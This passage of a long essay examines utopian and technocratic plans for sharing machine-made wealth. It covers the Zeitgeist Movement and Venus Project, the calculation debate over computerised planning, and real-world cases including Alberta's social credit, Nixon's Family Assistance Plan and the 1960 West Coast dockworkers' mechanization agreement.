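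Nobody could have counted the members accurately, because people could join without filling in a form. Anyone who supported the proposals and did something to promote them was a member, even if they only posted links alone at home. The Zeitgeist Movement even told readers, "We are all in The Zeitgeist Movement whether we like it or not." In 1934 people could tell from the Utopian Society's accounts that its membership numbers were inflated, but a movement without formal members has no record of dues to check its claims against.

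### The separation of 2011

The Zeitgeist Movement was at first the "activist and communication arm" of the Venus Project, as Joseph put it in a lecture transcribed in VoiceTube's *Where Are We Going?*. The partnership ended in April 2011 in an apparent power struggle, according to the online encyclopaedia article *The Zeitgeist Movement*. Joseph remarked that the Venus Project did not exist without his movement.

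He had a point about publicity, since few people had heard of Fresco before the second film. But Fresco had supplied the designs and most of the theory, so each side could believe the other depended on it. The Venus Project later raised money for its own film. In a seminar that November, transcribed in Amara's *November 13 2011 Online Seminar*, a speaker said that supporters had to use money to make the idea come true, and that money would become obsolete as more people joined.

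The Zeitgeist Movement soon had its own quarrels. Later in 2011 it deleted its global discussion forum. Several contributors to DJP's thread blamed Joseph, who had reportedly complained of "useless noise", and said he had not consulted the members. Brian, who was active in the movement, added that Joseph had issued a mission statement without asking the chapters and refused to recognise a volunteer project to connect them online.

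These complaints come from a rival group's forum. Joseph said the movement had no leaders, but Ivysyn accuses him of controlling the chapters from above. That may exaggerate his power, because a member of the Belgian chapter wrote in the same thread that he was happy with his local projects and did not care what happened to the wider movement. But members who did care could not vote to overrule Joseph.

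Fresco died in 2017, aged 101. His partner, Roxanne Meadows, and a few colleagues have continued the Venus Project and discuss its future in P2P Foundation's *Evolution of the Venus Project*. Another group has republished the organisation's answers to 108 common questions in *faq jacque fresco and the venus project*. That group considers the pre-2018 Venus Project the original and says it is continuing Fresco's work. The Zeitgeist Movement's book and films are still in circulation, but Dan Mullen writes about the movement in the past tense in *Zeitgeist*, a recent socialist critique.

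### How the old system was supposed to end

The Zeitgeist Movement gave its fullest account of the transition in the seventeenth essay of its 2014 book. It considered a change in people's values the most important requirement and described two ways the rest might follow.

In the first, governments, businesses and the public all agree to the change. They make food, utilities, basic goods and transport free, one after another, as automation improves. If machines take over half of a workforce's work, everyone keeps a job but works four hours a day instead of eight, for half the pay. The free goods make up for the lost wages.

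Halving a household's pay in exchange for free goods works only if those goods used to take at least half of its income. A family that earns $3,000 a month and spends $1,200 of it on those goods would have $1,500 left for rent and everything else, which used to cost $1,800. The Zeitgeist Movement allowed for higher hourly pay where the cut was not feasible, but employers would have to agree to that. The owners of farms and power stations would also have to give away what they now sell. The movement admitted that it would probably never happen this way.

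The Zeitgeist Movement's second scenario, "The Real World", starts without public consent. It relies partly on crises to make people lose confidence in the present system. The movement said it did not want to cause harm, but regarded such pressures as "a form of mobilizing incentive". The financial crisis of 2008 was such a crisis, and it probably won Joseph many viewers. But governments and central banks decided how to respond, and they rescued the banks.

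Activists were meanwhile supposed to build small systems that worked without money. In a time bank, for instance, someone might earn an hour of childcare by doing an hour of plumbing. The Toronto chapter had a tool library. These schemes can make life easier for people who are short of money, but members still need money for bills such as electricity.

The movement had less interest in protest, which its book described as "piling into a parking lot and yelling at buildings", though it accepted that protest could draw attention to an issue. In late 2011, during the Occupy protests against inequality, one contributor to DJP's thread picked up a London Zeitgeist leaflet at the camp outside St Paul's Cathedral. Many of the campers wanted to reform the monetary system, but according to the leaflet, even a reformed system would keep producing poverty. The leaflet therefore offered the protesters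 no demand that would be enough.

The Zeitgeist Movement hoped to persuade people mainly by showing them what was possible. Volunteers would use a website to redesign the surface of the earth, region by region, ignoring countries and property rights. The movement expected that once people saw how much better their region could be, they would want the design built. But anyone who tried to build it would immediately have to deal with the countries and property rights it ignored.

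The book also has a story about a poor country rich in resources, perhaps in Latin America. A relative of one of its leaders attends a Zeitgeist conference and tells the government, which adopts the system and stops all foreign trade. The people prosper, neighbouring countries join, and in time the world unites. The authors conceded that they had ignored the international pressures that would certainly cause conflict. Such pressures had helped wreck Allende's much less ambitious programme in Chile, which kept both money and foreign trade.

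At least one supporter, S.V., directly asked the White House to start funding the Venus Project, in the February 2013 petition *Fund the Venus Project*.

### Basic income as a first step

Joseph's third film ends with people dumping their money outside central banks while soldiers and police put down their weapons. L'Hirondelle, who campaigned for a guaranteed income, liked most of the film but objected to this ending. L'Hirondelle argued that a worldwide breakdown would hurt the most vulnerable people first, so people had a duty to try a basic income before letting that happen. L'Hirondelle suspected that the movement disliked money too much to use it even temporarily, and called this "puritanical".

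Joseph had said in an interview that he would prefer a quick, deliberate change to a breakdown, but did not expect such a change without a crisis. The movement then shifted a little. In September 2012 it published an article in favour of basic income as a transition, and in the 2014 book it said that an unconditional income would eliminate general poverty. But the authors gave the idea one paragraph before returning to their design projects, which they considered more important.

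This seems to me-too casually dismissive of a measure that, by their own account, would end poverty.

 It would also have given their supporters a law to campaign for and a way to tell which politicians were on their side.

### Owners, experts and readiness

Ivysyn, an anarchist who once admired the films, argues that the movement reversed cause and effect. People value profit because a minority owns the means of production and everyone else has to work for it. A change in culture will not make that minority give up its property, which it has often defended by force, as in Spain in the 1930s.

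The Zeitgeist Movement was less naive about the rich than this suggests. It cited psychological studies in which wealthier people showed less compassion, and predicted that they would isolate themselves as conditions got worse. It also agreed that the market shapes people's values. This made its strategy harder to defend, because people would have to acquire new values while still living under the old system. The movement answered that time banks and similar projects could create the right conditions on a small scale. Ivysyn would rely on a militant workers' movement instead, but workers lose some of their power to stop production as machines take over their jobs.

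Fresco knew that people with an advantage resist change. In *Designing the Future* he gave the example of cavalry officers who had delayed the development of the tank. He wrote that the German invasion of Poland proved them wrong. But landlords who refuse a resource-based economy keep collecting rent, so they don't face the pressure to change that the risk of defeat puts on an army.

*The Problem with "Zeitgeist"* (2009), an anonymous essay on The Anarchist Library, raises the same difficulty about a model city. It predicts that the authorities would invade or even bomb any city that rejected government and money. If supporters bought the land instead, they would be property owners like any others. Buying the land is much more likely, and Florida did let Fresco build on his site. A law-abiding model city would probably be left in peace, but it would need money for medicines and machine parts,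 and its neighbours could admire it without copying it.

The same author feared that a movement with so much faith in science would produce a new bureaucracy of scientists. Mullen makes a similar argument from a socialist position. He shares the aim of a world without money, but thinks most people would still be carrying out other people's plans, with technical experts in place of owners. The movement replied that anyone could contribute designs online, much as people edit Wikipedia, and that the scientific method would settle their disagreements. Open access would help people spot mistakes, but not choose between the valley and the trains. Whoever ran the website would still make the final decision, as the users of the deleted forum had discovered.

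Lescure belonged to EOS, a small technocratic group that also wanted a resource-based economy. He compared the plan to wait for a collapse with the myth of the phoenix, and traced the idea of waiting to Technocracy Incorporated. In the second film, Fresco had seemed to urge people to stop working and help the system fail. Lescure thought this would be disastrous because the movement had no infrastructure of its own and no trained people to keep essential services running. He expected a realistic transition to take several decades of building and experimenting.

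He was probably right about this, but his own group, EOS, could not do the work. He wrote that EOS was highly organised but had barely enough active members for the most essential tasks, while the Zeitgeist Movement had thousands of potential members and too little organisation.

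## Would better computers have made these plans work?

Fresco expected computers to replace prices and politicians, and computers have become far faster since he drew up his plans. A single modern graphics chip could do in under ten minutes all the arithmetic that Glushkov thought a year of Soviet planning required. Shalizi remarks in his notes on Project Cybersyn that the project's software would now run on anyone's phone.

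Computing time was only one of the obstacles. Planners also need honest data, knowledge that nobody has recorded, and agreement on what the plan is for. In 1920, before electronic computers existed, economists began arguing about whether planners could calculate at all.

### Mises and the missing prices

The Austrian economist Mises asked in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920) how a socialist state would decide whether to build a railway. The line would make transport cheaper, but it would use up iron, coal, machinery and labour. A private company can add these up in money because it pays a price for each of them. If the state owns all the iron and coal, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market price. Officials would know how many tonnes of material and hours of labour the railway needed, but not whether the savings were worth it, so Mises thought they would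 be "groping in the dark".

He also rejected hours of labour as a substitute for money. Two articles might each take ten hours to make, including the work of extracting their materials, even though one uses twice as much of a scarce raw material. Technocracy's energy charge has the same weakness.

Mises thought planners would know what they wanted but would struggle to find the cheapest way to produce it. A society could easily decide, he wrote, that it preferred 1,000 hectolitres of wine to 500 of oil. He accepted that money could not measure some things, such as the beauty of a waterfall that a waterworks might spoil, but thought people could weigh these directly. One person can do that, but a town whose residents disagree about the waterfall needs some way to settle the matter.

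### A plan for two products

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich found a way to compare inputs without a market. In 1939 he developed linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when each extra unit of a product uses the same inputs and adds the same value as the last.

Suppose a factory makes tractors and boilers. Each takes one hour on the factory's machines, but a tractor needs two tonnes of steel and a boiler only one. The factory has 100 machine-hours and 150 tonnes of steel. The planners have decided to count a tractor as 3 points and a boiler as 2. If *x* is the number of tractors and *y* the number of boilers, they want to:

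- maximise 3*x* + 2*y*
- with *x* + *y* ≤ 100 machine-hours
- and 2*x* + *y* ≤ 150 tonnes of steel.

If the factory makes only tractors, it runs out of steel after 75 of them and scores 225 points. If it makes only boilers, it runs out of machine time after 100 and scores 200. The best plan is 50 of each, which uses up both inputs and scores 250.

With one more tonne of steel, the factory could make a tractor instead of a boiler in the same machine time and gain 1 point. With one more machine-hour, it could make two boilers instead of a tractor from the same steel, again gaining 1 point. Each input therefore has a shadow price of 1.

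These shadow prices would help the officials with the railway. If an engineer suggests a method that saves a tonne of steel but takes an extra half-hour of machine time, the factory should adopt it, because the steel is worth 1 point and the machine time half a point. Nobody has to own or sell the steel to work this out. Planners who have the right figures and have chosen the points can therefore have a common unit without a market in production goods, which Mises wrongly thought impossible.

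Now suppose the planners count a tractor as 1 point and a boiler as 2.

| | Tractor 3, boiler 2 | Tractor 1, boiler 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan | 50 tractors, 50 boilers | No tractors, 100 boilers |
| Unused steel | None | 50 tonnes |
| Shadow price of a machine-hour | 1 | 2 |
| Shadow price of a tonne of steel | 1 | 0 |
| Engineer's steel-saving method | Adopt | Reject |

The factory has the same machines, steel and staff in both columns, but someone has chosen different weights. As a result, the factory stops making tractors, and a method that looked efficient becomes wasteful.

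Planners need to assign weights to the products, and they cannot work them out from facts about the factory. The weights do not always have to be exact. If a boiler counts as 2, any weight between 2 and 4 for a tractor leads to the same plan.

### How long would the calculation take?

In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange answered Mises by proposing that a planning board set the prices of inputs by trial and error. The board would raise a price when demand exceeded supply and lower it when supply exceeded demand. In *The Computer and the Market*, Lange (1967) thought a computer could do the same job without the trial and error. He expected it to solve the equations in less than a second, and described the market as a computing device of the "preelectronic age". He accepted that some problems might be too big for any computer, and that socialist countries would go on selling consumer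 goods in shops.

Shalizi (2012) argues in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* that a computer would need far longer than a second to plan a whole economy. The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. A good program could solve a linear problem with that many variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer, and Shalizi generously assumed it would take one second. But a coat in Moscow is no use to somebody in Smolensk, so the planners would have to treat each product in each place as a separate variable. With only a thousand places, they would have 12 billion variables.

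For the best methods with guaranteed running times that Shalizi knew of, the number of steps grew roughly as the number of variables to the power of 3.5. A thousand times as many variables therefore meant about 30 billion times as many steps. If the smaller problem took one second, the larger one would take roughly a thousand years. Calculating only the shadow prices, and letting factories trade at them, would be no quicker.

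Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, had arrived at 17 minutes, but for an easier task. They wanted to balance a plan, which means starting from a list of the final goods people should receive and working out how much of everything industry must produce to supply them. Suppose a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and mining a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel. To deliver 100 tonnes of steel, the country needs 50 tonnes of coal, which takes another 5 tonnes of steel, which takes another 2.5 tonnes of coal, and so on. The amounts shrink quickly, and the totals come to about 105.3 tonnes of steel and 52.6 of coal.

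With 10 million products, the standard method would have taken a supercomputer of the mid-1980s about 1.5 million years. But a product might have only a hundred direct inputs, and a program that skips all the others can finish in minutes. The result still does not show whether a different list of goods would make better use of the same resources, a harder question that linear programming is meant to answer.

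Faster methods have since reduced Shalizi's estimate too. *PDLP* (2025) describes a program that takes many quick steps towards the best plan instead of fewer slow ones. Its developers tested it on eleven very large problems. Two older methods could solve only three of them within six days. In *D-PDLP* (2026), Li, Huang and colleagues spread the work over eight graphics chips and solved a problem with 126 million variables in 504 seconds. If the time grew only in proportion to the number of variables, a problem with 12 billion would take about 13 hours.

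That is probably too hopeful. The test problem involved sending goods through a network, and each variable appeared in only about two of the constraints. A tractor factory's output would affect many more constraints. A problem a hundred times larger would also need far more chips, and Li and colleagues found that slow connections between machines limit how far their method can scale. Even so, the thousand-year figure is no longer a good reason to call planning impossible.

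The newer programs also weaken another of Shalizi's arguments. He thought planners would save very little time by accepting a rougher answer, which was true of the methods he described. *PDLP* and its successors get much of their speed by computing only approximate solutions, and most ministries would gladly accept a plan within 1 per cent of the best.

Fixed costs are a harder problem. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs fuel and a crew even if it is nearly empty, so the first passenger costs far more than the hundredth. Linear programming cannot represent this, and Shalizi knew of no general method that could quickly find the best plan when such costs were included, though planners might still find a good one. Markets also handle fixed costs badly, because such costs tend to produce monopolies.

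### What the planners are not told

Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian economist, would not have expected a faster program to solve the planners' problem. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) wrote that if planners had all the relevant information, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic". But he thought they could never have it, because it exists only in scattered pieces. A manager knows that a machine is standing idle this afternoon, and a shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. By the time a statistician has counted the idle machines and half-empty ships, the chance to use them has gone.

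Hayek thought prices avoided this difficulty. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers around the world use less of it or switch to something else, though hardly any of them need to know about the mine.

In the tractor factory, the planners believe that a boiler takes a tonne of steel. A foreman may have noticed that he can cut boiler doors from the scraps left over from tractors. If he never tells the planners, the computer will find the best plan for the wrong figures. In Cottrell and Cockshott's summary, the economist Don Lavoie's view is that the equations "cannot be set up in the first place".

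They hoped that cheap personal computers in every enterprise, together with standard product codes, would collect the data. Businesses now record much more than they did in 1945, and a sensor can report an idle machine within seconds. Hayek therefore went too far when he wrote that this kind of knowledge could not, by its nature, enter into statistics. His argument is stronger for the foreman's idea, which he may not think of unless he has a reason to save steel.

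Dishonest data is a different problem. Soviet managers understated their supplies. If the manager of the tractor factory does the same and reports 130 tonnes of steel instead of 150, the computer will order 30 tractors and 70 boilers. This is the best plan for 130 tonnes, and nothing in the calculation will show that the figure is wrong. Shalizi wrote that planners can allow for random errors, which tend to cancel out, but that he knew of "no good mathematical way" to deal with lies.

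### Who chooses the weights?

Kantorovich avoided the question of how to weight different goods by assuming that planners wanted as much as possible of a "given assortment" of them. The factory would make 50 tractors and 50 boilers if planners wanted equal numbers, or 25 tractors and 75 boilers if they wanted three boilers for every tractor. Shalizi objects that somebody still has to choose the ratio.

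To plan a whole economy, somebody would have to choose billions of weights, which set how much each good in each place counts relative to the others. No planner has an opinion about the value of light-blue cotton sheets in Smolensk compared with towels in Minsk, so most of the weights would be arbitrary. A parliament could vote on a summary, such as more housing and fewer cars, and leave the details to the planning staff. But those details include where the housing goes and who gets it, so the staff would be making political decisions too. A dictator would also have to leave these details to the staff.

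Large companies already plan by computer. Shalizi thinks this works because profit gives them a goal that is "both unambiguous and blinkered". A supermarket chain can plan deliveries to a thousand shops without considering whether people would rather have libraries. A government running a centrally planned economy cannot simply maximise the country's profit, because it would be setting the prices that determine that profit.

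Markets have weights too, since people with more money have more influence over what firms produce. As a result, Shalizi writes, "the whims of the rich matter more than the needs of the poor". He thinks markets would work much better if incomes were more equal, but doubts that politicians would bring this about.

Cottrell and Cockshott would have voters decide how much of the country's labour goes to investment, public services and personal consumption. Workers would receive certificates for their hours, and what they bought with them would guide the production of consumer goods. Suppose a coat takes ten hours of labour to make and sells out at a price of ten hours. The shops raise the price to twelve, and because this is more than the labour needed to make the coat, the next plan includes more coats. If coats go unsold and the price falls to eight, the next plan includes fewer.

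This is a better answer than Scott's or Fresco's, because it gives people a vote on the budget and a way to show what they want. It also keeps much of what Scott and Fresco hoped to abolish, including elections and prices that change with demand. Cottrell and Cockshott think Soviet planning failed partly because suitable computers did not yet exist. The lack of computers may explain some of the incoherent plans, but faster machines would not have made the managers honest or let the public choose the plan.

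### Does advanced AI change the answer?

AI has already reduced the computing time, at least in theory. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the number of steps needed to multiply two large matrices, or tables of numbers, grows as their width to the power of 9/4 (Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). This matters for planning because some methods can solve a linear program in roughly the time it takes to multiply two matrices (see the papers cited in *A Matrix Lee-Sidford Barrier and Faster Semidefinite Programming*, 2026). At that rate, a thousand times as many variables would need about 5.6 million times as many steps, and Shalizi's thousand years would shrink to about 65 days. Such methods often need a lot of extra computation that this estimate leaves out, so programs like *PDLP* are likely to remain more useful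 in practice.

A planned economy would not necessarily serve people better than a market just because it could calculate faster. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared the two in simulated economies with 150 industries. The planner was a set of equations and fixed rules, not an advanced AI model. Each system received a loss score that combined problems such as unmet needs, inequality and pollution. The planner's average loss was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for the market, and the planner did better under every set of weights the program tried for these problems.

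But the simulation favoured the planner, as Fernández Salguero acknowledges. The planner knew exactly which inputs each industry needed, which is much of what Hayek said planners could not know, while the firms made no use of this information. In one typical run, about 41 per cent of industries had no firms, so the market could hardly have supplied their products. By assumption, the planner also never violated anybody's rights. In another test, participants lost by exaggerating in their reports, but only under penalties designed to deter that kind of exaggeration. Fernández Salguero concludes that the results do not establish that planning is superior.

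A modern AI model could do more than this planner. It could read a factory's maintenance records, ask the foreman about the scraps and compare the manager's figures with the electricity bill. This would give planners some of the knowledge Hayek thought they would miss, and make crude lies riskier. But the foreman would still need a reason to answer, and the manager could use his own AI model to make false figures look consistent.

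Planners could instead put an AI model in each factory and let it make decisions using local information. This would be close to Hayek's solution, which was to leave decisions to the person on the spot. The models would still require something like a price to show how badly other factories needed steel.

AI could also estimate billions of weights from what people buy and say, so that planners would not have to invent them. Suppose it did this perfectly and found that farmers value a tractor at 3 and a boiler at 2, while townspeople value a tractor at 1 and a boiler at 2. The best plan would be 50 tractors and 50 boilers if farmers' views made up 51 per cent of the total, but no tractors and 100 boilers if they made up 49 per cent. A less crude formula would change the plan more gradually, but somebody would still have to decide how much each group's wishes should count.

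## What happened when plans to share machine-made wealth reached governments and employers?

Some plans for sharing the gains from machines reached people with the power to carry them out. In 1935 Alberta, Canada, elected a government that had promised everyone a monthly dividend, which it never paid. The US House of Representatives twice passed a guaranteed income for families, but the Senate never did. Dockworkers on the US West Coast won money and job guarantees in 1960 in return for accepting machines. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982. All four plans kept money and prices, and their supporters worked through elections, legislatures or wage bargaining.

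### Alberta votes for a dividend

The British engineer C. H. Douglas developed the theory of social credit to explain why people went without goods that industry could easily make. He blamed a shortage of purchasing power. Suppose a boot factory spends $60 on wages and dividends for each batch of boots, and $40 on leather and loan interest. It must charge at least $100, but according to Douglas it has given people only $60 to spend. He wanted the state to fill the gap by issuing new credit to everybody.

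However, most of the other $40 eventually becomes somebody's income too, because the tanner uses his part to pay wages and the bank uses its part to pay clerks. People may still spend less than they earn, as they did in the Depression, and a government can then help reopen idle factories by handing out money. Douglas had a useful remedy for 1935, but he was wrong to think that every modern economy permanently needs it.

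William Aberhart, a school principal and radio preacher in Calgary, took up the theory in 1932 and spread it through Sunday broadcasts and study groups. In *William Aberhart on Social Credit, 1934* (Aberhart, 1934), he proposed that a provincial credit house should give each citizen a monthly credit of "say twenty-five dollars", enough for the bare necessities. The technocrats also had study groups, but Aberhart turned his into a political party. On 22 August 1935 it won 54 per cent of the vote and 56 of the 63 seats. The governing United Farmers lost all their seats.

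Aberhart said he would fund the dividend with a levy on the "unearned increment", roughly the gains that owners had not worked for, while a commission set a just price for goods. G. G. McGeer, the mayor of Vancouver, had campaigned for the Liberals, and Ashburton Guardian's *Social Credit* (1935) quotes him calling the promise "the most cruel hoax ever perpetrated on a suffering people". The arithmetic supports his criticism. Judging by the turnout, about 370,000 people could vote, and paying each of them $25 a month would have cost more than $9 million a month, or about $110 million a year. That was far more than a farming province could raise in taxes during a depression.

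Aberhart needed to create credit, but Canada's constitution gave control of banking to the federal government. *Social Credit Regime* (Otago Daily Times, 1935) reported that issuing scrip, or substitute money, would be illegal under the Bank Act. The federal government intended to act only if the scrip interfered with business in other provinces.

A year after the election, Aberhart tried a small issue of 250,000 one-dollar "prosperity certificates", mostly to pay for road building, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Social Credit* (1936). The government taxed each certificate at a cent a week and promised to exchange it for ordinary money within two years. Albertans called the certificates velocity dollars because people had a reason to spend them before the next cent fell due. Over two years the tax would come to $1.04 on each dollar, so the holders would have paid for the redemption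 themselves.

The certificates fell far short of a dividend. The whole issue, shared equally among the voters, would have given each a single payment of about 68 cents. Many businesses refused to take the certificates. Time's *Canada* quotes angry believers in social credit, who complained that the certificates had "nothing whatever in common with Social Credit".

In the spring of 1937, 22 of the party's legislators rebelled because they still had no dividend to show their voters. Aberhart stayed in office by handing economic policy to a Social Credit Board, which hired two of Douglas's associates from Britain. That August the legislature met for three days and passed laws to force the banks to supply the credit. The federal government cancelled the banking laws within weeks, using its power to disallow provincial legislation. It later disallowed other laws from the programme, and the Supreme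 Court of Canada ruled that some were beyond the province's powers.

Federal intervention stopped the programme, but the dividend would have had problems anyway. The Otago Daily Times noted that Alberta would need a large foreign exchange fund. Albertans bought many goods from outside the province, and a manufacturer in Ontario would have had no use for credits he could spend only in Alberta, so the province would have had to find Canadian dollars for those purchases.

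The Social Credit party long outlasted its promise of a dividend. It had governed for almost twenty years when Mallory's *Social Credit and the Federal Power in Canada* (1954) was published, and the book's foreword describes it as one of Canada's most vigorous opponents of radical economic reform. The war and the prosperity that followed had removed much of the demand for a dividend.

### The Triple Revolution and the automation commission

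In March 1964, 26 writers, academics and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. They included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and James Boggs, a Detroit car worker. They called themselves the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) and saw revolutions under way in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", by which they meant the combination of computers with self-regulating machines.

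Like the technocrats, the committee argued that machines were breaking the link between jobs and incomes, and so depriving industry of customers. But it wanted to keep money and elections. It asked the government to guarantee every individual and family "an adequate income as a matter of right", and wanted elected representatives to control any planning. It did not say how large the income should be or what it would cost.

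The committee noted that official unemployment had stayed at 5.5 per cent or more in the 1960s. It estimated that over 8 million people wanted work and had none, about twice the official number, which left out those who had given up looking. It credited private industry's own efforts with only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962.

The members disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Most wanted to train an extra 100,000 teachers a year, spend at least $2 billion a year on public works and build up to a million low-cost homes annually. Boggs and the economist Robert Theobald objected in a footnote that machines would fill any new conventional jobs, so these measures belonged to the old economy. Their objection was reasonable, since the memorandum itself called promises of jobs "a cruel and dangerous hoax". But public works could have helped the unemployed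 within a year or two, while a guaranteed income had hardly any support in Congress.

The White House replied two weeks later with a polite letter that mentioned the president's war on poverty and his request for a commission on technology. Congress created the commission in August. Its fourteen members included Walter Reuther, who led the car workers' union, and the economist Robert Solow. Thomas Watson of IBM joined later but dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company made them.

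The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress rejected the committee's forecast, concluding that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Its 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, argued that unemployment rises when total spending grows too slowly to buy what a growing and more productive workforce can produce. Between 1953 and 1960 the economy grew by 2.4 per cent a year, and another 0.4 of a percentage point would have stopped unemployment from rising. Tax cuts then helped raise growth to more than 4.5 per cent a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6 per cent at the end of 1960 to 4.1 per cent five years later.

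This was strong evidence against *The Triple Revolution*. If machines had been making workers unnecessary, extra spending would have raised output without much extra hiring. But the commission had shown only that people were still useful in 1966, and the economist Wassily Leontief described how that could change. In *The New York Review of Books* that December, he imagined a National (Horse) Commission reporting in 1907. America's horses were multiplying, eating more oats per head and working shorter hours, so the horse commission would have predicted more of the same. The number of horses peaked at about 20 million in 1910, and then cars, lorries and tractors replaced them. No amount of government spending on work that horses could do would have saved their jobs for long.

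Leontief added that a horse with shares or land would have prospered, and asked what would have happened if horses had had the vote. He thought the real issue was how technology would change the bargaining strength of workers and owners. In a rich democracy, he argued, the distribution of income depended less and less on blind economic forces and more on votes and political influence. The comparison with horses holds only if machines can do nearly everything better and more cheaply than people, which was far from true in 1966. The commission was right about the 1960s but had no answer for the case Leontief described.

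Its proposals were bolder than its diagnosis. It recommended an initial $2 billion for 500,000 public service jobs and asked Congress to study a negative income tax, under which the government would pay people whose income fell below a set level. Existing welfare programmes took away a dollar of benefit for every dollar a family earned. If the government instead guaranteed a family $2,400 a year and took back 50 cents of each dollar earned, a family earning $2,000 would receive $1,400 and have $3,400 in total. Under the old rule it would have had $2,400, the same as if the parents had not worked. Estimates of the cost ran from $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year, depending mainly on how high the government set the income floor.

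The commission supported a guaranteed income because the country could afford it, not out of "fear of technological change". The case for it no longer depended on the prediction that jobs were disappearing, but without that prediction it seemed less urgent.

### How the Family Assistance Plan died

President Richard Nixon brought the idea to Congress. In his *Address to the Nation on Domestic Programs* (1969), he called the welfare system "a colossal failure" that trapped the poor and burdened taxpayers. His Family Assistance Plan would have given a family of four with no other income a federal payment of $1,600 a year. According to the Nixon Foundation (2014), parents would have had to find work or enrol in job training. Nixon denied that the plan was a guaranteed income, but the historian Michelmore considers it essentially one for families with children. Single people and childless couples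 would have received nothing.

The plan got through the House largely because of Wilbur Mills, the Democrat who chaired its tax committee. Mills was sceptical at first, and his opposition would have killed the bill, according to Time. In 1971, Time reported that he came to believe Nixon would use the issue against the Democrats in the next two elections if they blocked it. His committee approved the bill by 21 votes to 3. The full House passed it in April 1970 by 243 to 155, according to Voteview's *91st Congress > House > Vote 222* (1970).

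The Senate Finance Committee had more conservative leaders and different worries. Its staff prepared charts for *Material Related to Administration Revision of H.R. 16311* (1970) showing how many people would join the 10 million already on welfare. The staff also calculated, city by city, what work was worth to a family earning $3,000. This was a real weakness in the plan because poor families often received several benefits at once, and programme rules that might be sensible separately would together take away most of the reward for working. If a mother earned an extra $100 but lost $50 of family assistance and $25 of food stamps, and her public housing rent rose by $20, she would keep only $5.

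According to Doff's *Nixon's Family Assistance Plan*, conservatives feared that the plan would make more people dependent on the state, while liberals thought the payments were too low. Welfare in many northern states already paid more than the plan's $1,600. The National Welfare Rights Organization, which represented people on welfare, wanted $5,500 for a family of four and campaigned against the bill. These opposing objections made a compromise very difficult. A higher payment might have won over some liberals, but it would have cost more and covered more families, which conservatives opposed. A stricter work rule might have appealed to conservatives but put off liberals.

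The Senate committee rejected the plan in 1970. Nixon tried again the following year, proposing $2,400 for a family of four. Opponents in the House failed to remove the plan from the new bill, losing by 187 to 234 (Voteview, *92nd Congress > House > Vote 99*, 1971), but the Senate committee rejected it again. The Nixon Library (2023) dates the end of the proposals to 1972. By then, Michelmore writes, the administration had disowned the plan.

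The working poor had the most to gain from the welfare bill, but they had no organisation pressing senators to vote for it. The automation commission had estimated that about half of the nearly 35 million Americans in poverty belonged to families whose breadwinner worked full-time. Most of these families got no welfare, and the bill would have entitled them to help for the first time. When Congress passed the rest of the bill in October 1972, it did create a federal minimum income for the old, the blind and the disabled. The old had been a force in Congress since the Townsend clubs of the 1930s, and few senators worried that a pension would stop them from working.

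### What the dockworkers sold

Dockworkers on the West Coast were already facing automation while Washington was debating it. Over decades, their union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), had built up rules that limited how employers could use labour. The rules set a maximum load for each hoist and fixed the size of gangs. In some ports, half of a gang rested while the other half worked. Men sometimes had to unload a pallet on the dock and restack the same goods before a crane could lift them.

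These rules protected jobs but made shipping slow and expensive. According to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, the union's leader, Harry Bridges, and his colleagues thought that continuing to resist new machinery would eventually lead to a showdown they might lose. From 1957 they treated the rules as a kind of property the employers could buy. Both sides set out the terms in the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960).

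Employers could now change their methods, use labour-saving machines and stop hiring men they did not need, as long as they did not make individuals work at an unsafe or exhausting pace. If the two sides disagreed about how many men a new machine required, employers could use their own number until an arbitrator decided. In return, employers added $5 million a year for five and a half years to the $1.5 million already collected, for a total of $29 million.

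Part of the money guaranteed each man a certain number of paid hours, and the rest went on retirement and other benefits. Suppose the guarantee is 35 hours a week. If a new machine cuts a man's work to 28 hours, the fund pays him for the other seven, but it pays him nothing if his hours fall because trade is slack. The guarantee was also limited, because the fund would reduce everyone's benefits proportionately if the money ran short.

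The union had won the fund because its members could stop the ships, but it agreed to a penalty for strikes. If dockworkers stopped work in breach of the agreement, the employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day, one day's share of the annual $5 million.

Only "present fully registered" men could claim from the fund. These "A" men were union members with first choice of jobs. *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960* explains that partly registered "B" men could receive ordinary welfare benefits under the union's contracts but nothing from the fund. Casual workers, whom employers took on for busy days, had no claim either, and neither did the men who would have joined the docks in the 1960s if machines had not replaced them. Employers could reduce the workforce without sacking any "A" men by not replacing all those who retired. This was humane to men who already had good jobs, but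 their sons would have to find other work.

FoundSF puts the industry's savings over the contract at about $200 million, so the fund was worth roughly 15 per cent of the savings. The dockworkers' total share was larger because they also got wage rises and better pensions. Even so, the employers paid little to get rid of the rules, and some members had opposed giving them up at all.

The agreement ran until July 1966. By then, ships were carrying more and more of their cargo in containers, which people could pack in warehouses far from the docks and outside the union's control. In 1971 the union demanded more of the container work and a full week's pay for its members even when there was no work. Its members struck for more than four months in 1971 and 1972. Later contracts allowed further automation. In a letter about a terminal at the Port of Los Angeles, the Pacific Maritime Association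 (2019) still cited the 1960 agreement as the start of a tradition of both sides accepting new technology. The union had to defend its share each time a contract expired, and could do so only while the ports needed its members.

### Alaska's dividend

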